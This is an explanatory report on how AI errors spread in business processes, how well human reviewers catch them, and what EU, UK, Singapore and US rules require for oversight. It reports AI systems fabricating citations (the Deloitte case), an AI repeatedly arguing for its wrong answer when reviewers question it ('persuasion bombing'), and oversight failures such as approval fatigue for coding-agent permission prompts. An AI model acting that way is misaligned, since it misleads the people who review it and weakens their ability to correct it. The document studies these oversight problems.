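When AI agents work in a chain, later agents correct some earlier mistakes, but perhaps not many. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed plan at the start was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. One reason is that each agent typically checks its own part of the work, and none checks the final result against the original request.

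A mistake can also become part of the company's records. Suppose an AI system invents a discount while summarising a supplier's contract, and someone saves the summary in the supplier's file. Nothing in the file would lead the next AI system or a new employee to doubt the discount. An auditor who checks a later payment against the file will find that the summary supports it.

Companies have so far built few such chains of agents on purpose. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in mid-2026, they found no company that had deliberately connected agents across several business functions. But agents that work for different employees may already affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code. Nobody designed these connections, so companies are unlikely to have assessed them.

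### Correlated errors

Human clerks mostly make different mistakes. One misreads handwriting and another forgets a discount, and a colleague who doesn't share the weakness may notice. If every department uses the same model, they all make the same mistakes, and a colleague who asks the model for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer. Reid and colleagues argue that this kind of shared error has no parallel in a workforce of independent people. That overstates the difference a little, because a badly written manual can also mislead a whole department, though some of its readers may object.

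Correlated errors make past losses a poor guide to future ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer's clerks independently misread 1% of its 20,000 invoices a year. They would make about 200 errors a year, and almost always between 160 and 240. Now suppose that a model reads the invoices instead, and that each year it has a 10% chance of developing a fault that makes it misread a tenth of them, but otherwise makes no errors. The long-run average is still 200 errors a year, but the model makes none in most years and 2,000 in about one year in ten. A finance director reviewing five years of records would have a 59% chance of finding no errors, and might reasonably conclude that the system was safe.

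Sampling can mislead in the same way. The 5% limit from a clean sample of 60 invoices holds only if the auditor picks each invoice at random. Suppose the auditor instead picks five suppliers at random and checks 12 invoices from each. If the model reads a given supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the 60 invoices test only five layouts. Even if the auditor finds no errors, the model could still be misreading invoices from as many as 45% of the suppliers. Clerks' mistakes depend much less on the supplier, so the same plan would have worked reasonably well for checking their work.

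Using a second model to check the first helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two people guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

The same problem can affect many companies at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misprice credit at the same time. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee said AI agents responding to similar information at different institutions could amplify market swings.

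### Fully automated decisions

The best recent figures on how much firms let AI decide come from the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 196 firms in the survey, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

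The 2% figure understates the change. Another 46% of firms had agents that act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. An agent that follows preset rules can still make thousands of decisions that nobody sees. These are also percentages of firms, so a bank with one such agent counts the same as a bank with a hundred.

Firms have been more cautious where mistakes are expensive. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. For automated messages to customers, the figure was 34%.

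The regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses and full autonomy in 2%. The newer survey's 2% is a share of firms rather than of AI uses, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed.

Checks after the event could catch some of what nobody reviews beforehand. In the 2026 survey, 94% of firms that answered the detailed questions had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

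## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

People who review AI output catch some of its errors but approve many others, including some they would not have made alone. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which looks for the same weakness in AI models, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a clerk pays for 800 parts because the software misread the quantity as 800. An error of omission is missing a problem that the software did not flag, such as a forged bank account.

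### Professionals who received wrong advice

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in cases with known answers. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice.

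Those averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, but the trial cannot separate the two because no group worked without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer each question alone, then showing them an AI system's answer with its sources and letting them revise. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians abandoned their correct answer 17 times, or about one in three.

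An earlier study of mammograms found much worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

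Some of this deference has little to do with AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, so the correct grade was easy to work out. When the work deserved an 8, making the 5 too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had graded it were still about 1.4 points off on average. The average error was another 0.3 points larger when the grade was labelled as AI's. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. The teachers were reluctant to move far from any grade already on the page.

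In hiring, an AI's error may not be visible in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five candidates to interview, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Four of the five were equally qualified, two of them white men and two men from one other racial group. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI recommended only one group, they followed it about 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and were not hiring professionals (University of Washington, 2025). But each choice was defensible on its own, so even a careful professional might need to see hundreds of decisions together to notice the bias.

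Professional recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which used data from a real recruitment platform. Their candidate lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation made them fairer still.

Evidence from auditing is less direct. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system rather than a person. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment measured how much managers trusted the AI's evidence, not whether they would catch its mistakes.

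A reviewer who asks an AI about a suspected error may get more arguments for its original answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that this often happened to Boston Consulting Group staff in a Harvard study, whose researchers called it "persuasion bombing".

### Permission prompts in a coding tool

The largest test of routine approval comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not show that they approved carelessly, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were evidently willing to refuse when they had something substantial to read.

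Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. Adding human review to the automated check would therefore have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point.

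Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was replacing the prompts with the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers with their own customer database at risk might read more carefully. Low stakes don't explain why detection fell during the session, though, because the early testers had no more at stake than the late ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". Many users had stopped reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

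### Vigilance, skill and time

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people struggle to supervise machines in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also lose their skills without practice, yet they are most likely to have to step in during unusual situations, which demand more skill than normal. Both problems get worse as the automation improves.

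Later experiments support the point about vigilance. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone reviewing an AI system with a 2% error rate is much closer to the second situation.

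Evidence on whether using AI erodes reviewers' own skill is newer and more limited. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

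People may also put in less effort when they expect the AI to be right. In "Falling Asleep at the Wheel" (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé than those with the worse AI, and judged the candidates less accurately. A company that improves its model may therefore gain less than it expects.

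Time pressure may weaken human review. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without a time limit. AI advice led them to move their estimate across a clinical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those moves were from right to wrong. The time limit did not make moves from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. Deadlines can also discourage checking, as some participants told Boston University researchers in a study covered by Scientific American.

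### Reviewers who resist bad advice

Some specialists are much harder to mislead. In a lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings but misled pathologists in only 12, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reader was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the first reader was AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

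Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

The pathologists and radiologists in these studies knew the work well and could see the original image. A manager who approves a payment based on an AI-written note has neither advantage, so we cannot assume that the manager will do as well as they did.

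### How much error does review remove?

Suppose an AI system makes errors at a rate *e*. Let *s* be the share of those errors that fall among the decisions people review, and *d* the chance that a reviewer detects and corrects an error they look at. The error rate that remains is:

*e* × (1 − *s* × *d*)

The company from the previous section makes 10,000 decisions a day. If 2% are wrong, there are 200 errors a day before review. Suppose its reviewers have time to check 1,000 decisions and catch half of the errors they see.

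- If the company picks the 1,000 at random, they contain a tenth of the errors. Review removes 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 errors and leaves 190, an error rate of 1.9%.
- If it picks 1,000 doubtful decisions that contain 60% of the errors, review removes 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 and leaves 140, an error rate of 1.4%.

Even perfect reviewers would remove only 20 errors from the random sample, so for this company, choosing the right decisions to review matters more than having better reviewers.

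If reviewers check everything, *s* equals 1 and the result depends only on *d*. The table applies detection rates from the experiments to the same 200 errors.

| Reviewers | Detection rate | Errors removed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in the study that Anthropic paid for | 13.6% | 27 |
| Least experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study | 19.8% | 40 |
| Most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study | 45.5% | 91 |
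| Physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues | 64.6% | 129 |

These rates are only rough guides for a business. The last one is generous because it covers only cases that the physicians had already got right on their own. Still, careful reviewers of 1,000 well-chosen decisions would remove more errors (60) than people who click through all 10,000 as the testers did (27).

The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. The random sample of 1,000 contains about 980 correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of those, they create about ten new errors and cancel the whole benefit. The targeted sample contains 880 correct decisions, so the same rate would create about nine new errors and still leave a net reduction of 51 errors.

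### Deloitte Australia's report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found that the report cited books and articles that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

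Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff had also used generative AI, without telling the department, to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. Deloitte acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte refunded A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the contract. Deloitte corrected the report but stood by its findings and recommendations.

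The case is at least as much about missing review as about unreliable AI, though news coverage focused on the AI. Anyone who had searched a library catalogue for the cited books would have found the problem in minutes. In the formula, *d* would have been high, but *s* was close to zero because nobody seems to have looked. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The staff involved may have thought of citations as formatting, which senior people rarely check.

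*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a later case, in which Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund in October 2026 after a report on universities turned out to contain fake references and wrong sums.

### Two objections to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that weak oversight can be worse than none. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies still make a faulty system look safe, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the system's output. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of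 oversight works. The public would then have a say on the plan.

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the people nearest to it, such as reviewers, take the blame, even though they may have had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Amazon's explanation of its Kiro outage as "user error" fits this pattern. The Deloitte case doesn't, at least in public, because the chief executive apologised on behalf of the firm.

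Green's evidence came from governments, but most of the argument applies to companies too. A bank that tells its regulator that a person approves every loan hasn't shown how many bad decisions that person stops. But if Green's conclusion is that people can't oversee AI at all, it goes too far. The lung pathologists resisted most of the bad advice, and the dermatologists did much better with AI than alone. Green's objection is strongest against companies that have never measured their reviewers' detection rate, which they can both measure and raise.

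### What improves detection?

One method is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance, although participants tended to dislike the ones that worked best. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), this result is unlikely to carry over unchanged to accountants, and compulsory checks can become "ceremonial" and make people cling to a mistaken first view. Deciding first is also not enough on its own, since the dermatologists did so and still gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Because the method takes about as long as working without AI, it makes most sense for a small number of important decisions.

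Companies can also plant known errors among the real work. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Planted errors also give the company an estimate of *d*. If a reviewer catches 9 of 20, the estimate is 45%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 23% to 68%. The company has to make sure a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer misses it, as Anthropic's researchers did.

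Limits on workload have less direct support. The fall from 17% to 5% during long coding sessions is a good reason to ask for fewer approvals, and so is the finding that recruiters made fairer lists when they deliberated more. But neither study shows how many decisions a person can review properly in a day. A company could find out by checking whether its reviewers miss more planted errors in the afternoon than in the morning.

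Visible sources can help reviewers catch AI errors, but they can also mislead them. When the dermatologists thought that none of the AI's citations supported its wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task. A picture of the delivery record next to the number that the software extracted from it would meet that condition, but a footnote to a book that the reviewer will never open would not.

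A second opinion from other models also looks promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. Because different models often make the same mistake, the rating will sometimes be green when it should be red.

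Simple warnings are inexpensive but less reliable. In the Boston University study *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The warning made people check the AI's summaries of sources more often, but had no significant effect on how often they checked its maths. Some participants said they had trusted AI to get the maths right.

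## What human oversight do laws and regulators require?

No general law in the European Union, Britain, Singapore or the United States requires a person to check every decision AI makes. Lawmakers have concentrated on decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, such as refusing a loan or a job, and regulators have added rules for particular industries, especially finance. A bank that lets AI refuse loans therefore has many more rules to comply with than the pump manufacturer would if it let AI approve its suppliers' invoices. Few of these rules would apply to the manufacturer, though it would still need evidence for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that its controls worked.

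Much of the law on human oversight tries to distinguish a person who reviews a case from one who only glances at an AI model's output and confirms it. Suppose a bank lends only to people who score 600 or more, and its AI model gives a loan applicant 540. The bank's software could send the refusal with nobody involved. A loan officer could glance at the score and confirm the refusal within seconds. Or the officer could read the application, notice that the score left out a second income, and approve the loan.

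### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes judging people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, but not reading invoices. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

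Article 14 applies to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
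- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already in financial law. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, describes the deployers' duties as a fairly natural extension of data protection and employment law. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

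The Act doesn't specify how much training is enough or how many cases an overseer should see. It also doesn't require a person to approve each refusal, so a bank could probably comply by having trained staff monitor the scoring system, with the power to stop it and to reverse individual refusals. A cautious bank would name those staff, teach them which applicants the model tends to misjudge, let them reverse a refusal without asking permission, and record each reversal.

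An officer with competence, training and authority could still miss most of the model's errors. The physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had plenty of competence and training. The provision on automation bias is also weak, because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the problem, and simple warnings had mixed results in the Boston University experiment.

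None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts. A transitional rule generally exempts systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an existing credit-scoring model for years before Article 14 applied to it.

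*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say simply that the Act "was delayed", because the amendments also added two prohibited practices. That is fair, but the guide's claim that nothing already in force was rolled back is too strong, because the amendments softened an existing duty to ensure that staff understand AI.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

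The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so the bank cannot wait until 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

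The word "solely" in Article 22 suggests that a company could avoid the rule by putting a person somewhere in the process. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture is not enough, such as having a loan officer glance at the score or an employee routinely apply it. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

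In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which had supplied a poor score to a bank that then refused the applicant a loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant would have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision and the bank could not have explained a score that it had not calculated.

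The ruling matters to any company that sells scores or rankings of people, because the way customers use them can determine the company's legal duties. A supplier of software that ranks job applicants may be making decisions under Article 22 if employers almost always reject the lowest-ranked applicants. The court did not define how strongly a customer must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had indicated that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the ruling gives little guidance to a lender that follows the score in 60% of cases and also weighs other evidence.

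The bank in the example calculates its own score, so it can't attribute the score to an outside agency. But the court looked at what happened in practice rather than who formally decided, and by the same reasoning it would probably give little weight to the review of a loan officer who confirms nearly every refusal.

A company must also be able to explain an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that counting the second income would have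 raised the score above 600.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, closes more of the gap for ordinary loans. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the decision. These rights apply even if the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the loan officer only glanced at the score.

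### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

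The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but under older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider other available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A bank could support its claim with records of how long officers spend on each file, which documents they open and how often they overturn the model. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

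The bigger change is that companies in Britain can now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, whereas in the EU they need one of the three exceptions. Companies in Britain must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health.

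This means that a bank has far less reviewing to do if it admits that a decision is automated. In an invented example, a bank refuses 1,000 loans a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every refusal before it goes out would take about 333 hours a week. If the bank automates the refusals and 3% of the applicants ask for a review, the reviews take only 10 hours. The bank has time to do those 30 reviews well, and it no longer has a reason to pretend that somebody read the other 970 applications. However, the 30 who ask may not be the applicants treated worst. People who assume that the computer was right, or who don't know that it missed an income, are unlikely to ask.

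### A named person who answers for the outcome

Britain's financial regulators also make individual executives answer for what happens in their area, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

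This regime makes it harder for a bank to blame its AI. If the model wrongly refuses thousands of loans, the executive in charge of lending can't pass the responsibility to the model, its supplier or the data scientists. But the regime gives applicants no rights and doesn't require a person to look at any particular loan.

What would count as reasonable steps is less clear, because the regulators did not write their guidance with autonomous AI in mind. It asks whether managers informed themselves about the business, delegated sensibly, supervised the people they delegated to and acted on warnings. For AI lending, this probably means that the executive should:

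- know which lending decisions the model makes, and approve its limits
- see regular figures on its errors, including good applicants that it refused
- make sure that someone independent has tested it
- be able to switch it off, with another way to process applications
- act when complaints or test results suggest a fault.

The best precedent involves ordinary software. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed the supplier running the move, and had relied too easily on the supplier's assurance that it was ready. An executive who accepts an AI supplier's claims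 about accuracy without asking for evidence would be in a similar position. So might an executive whose firm doesn't monitor its AI after launch, and this lack of monitoring seems to be common.

In its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are responsible for. The FCA had said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime.

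The committee had a good point about assurance. No executive can personally understand every part of a large model, so no bank could use one if the standard required that. But the regime would add very little if a supplier's certificate were enough. A sensible standard would lie between the two, and executives need to know roughly where before something goes wrong.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: institutions should make clear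 who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control AI from outside suppliers, and match their effort to the risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the MAS can use them when it inspects a bank.

The draft that the MAS published in November 2025 gives the clearest details of human oversight. According to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's account of the draft, the MAS expected the people who monitor AI to have the necessary capabilities and authority, and institutions to design their systems to make oversight easier. These expectations are close to Articles 14 and 26 of the EU Act, but they cover all AI use at financial institutions rather than a list of high-risk uses. In the draft, the MAS also expected institutions to keep an inventory of their AI and to rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they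 rely on it.

The reliance rating reflects both the AI's autonomy and the degree of human oversight. A bank could therefore presumably rate its loan model lower, and apply lighter controls, because an officer confirms each refusal. That would be a mistake if the officer only glances at the score. The bank could avoid it by measuring how many errors its officers catch before it counts their review as a reason for lighter controls.

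The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. The MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to the law firm Linklaters, but the final version has two stages. Institutions should meet the expectations on board oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. The draft placed human oversight of individual systems among the life cycle controls. If the final version keeps it there, a Singaporean bank should know which of its AI uses are riskiest a year before it has to show that competent people oversee them. That order makes sense because a bank can't assign overseers to systems it hasn't found, but it means customers wait longer for that oversight.

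The final guidelines keep institutions accountable for AI from outside suppliers, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. The draft took the same position. AI agents may need more detailed treatment, and Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Institutions that want practical help sooner can use a handbook that the MAS developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms and published in March 2026.

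### The White House Accord

The main recent American initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, applies to technology companies rather than to the businesses that use their products. It is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord may eventually lead to better information for banks about the models they buy, but it does not require a bank to have a person review a loan.

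In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Separate guidance for banks covers how they test their models.

### One refused loan under five sets of rules

The table compares the rules the bank would face in each place, assuming that it uses no sensitive data and that the officer in the last column reads the application and can approve it.

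| Rule | Start date | Software refuses the loan alone | An officer reviews it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | Allowed, if competent people oversee the system and can stop or override it | The officer needs competence, training, authority and support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Allowed only with a contractual need, legal authority or explicit consent, and with safeguards | Article 22 does not apply, unless the officer merely follows the score |
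| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | 5 February 2026 | Allowed, if the applicant gets information and can obtain a human review | The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply if the review is meaningful |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | 2016 for banks | Allowed, but a named executive must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | The same, and the executive should also know whether the review works |
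| Singapore's guidelines | October 2027 and October 2028 | Allowed, probably with a higher risk rating and stronger controls | Possibly a lower rating, if the officer has the necessary capability and authority |

The applicant is probably best protected in the EU, where they can ask for an explanation and a review whether or not an officer was involved. In Britain they have similar rights if the bank accepts that the decision was automated. If the bank says an officer was meaningfully involved, the applicant may have to dispute that first, without knowing how long the officer spent on the file.

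The bank's own records may not settle the matter either. Suppose the officer confirms 12,000 refusals in three months and overturns none. If the model wrongly refused 2% of these applicants, the officer missed 240 errors. But if the model is almost always right, a careful officer could produce the same record. The bank could test whether the officer catches errors by planting known ones in the queue. None of the five sets of rules expressly requires such a test, although it would be good evidence under all of them.

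## Which controls can companies put around AI outputs?

The rules on refused loans offer little guidance for everyday work such as handling invoices, so a company that uses AI for such work has to design most of its own controls. On 23 February 2026, COSO published a guide to designing them, which applies its 2013 internal control framework to generative AI. COSO's 2021 paper on AI used its enterprise risk management framework instead, according to *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from the Tennessee society of accountants (TSCPA).

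Because generative AI can be "confidently wrong", COSO says companies should treat its outputs as "claims requiring validation, rather than as facts". If the pump manufacturer's software extracts a quantity of 80 from a delivery record, the company needs other evidence for that number, such as the warehouse's own count, before it pays. It needs more evidence when a mistake would be expensive, spread quickly or be hard to notice.

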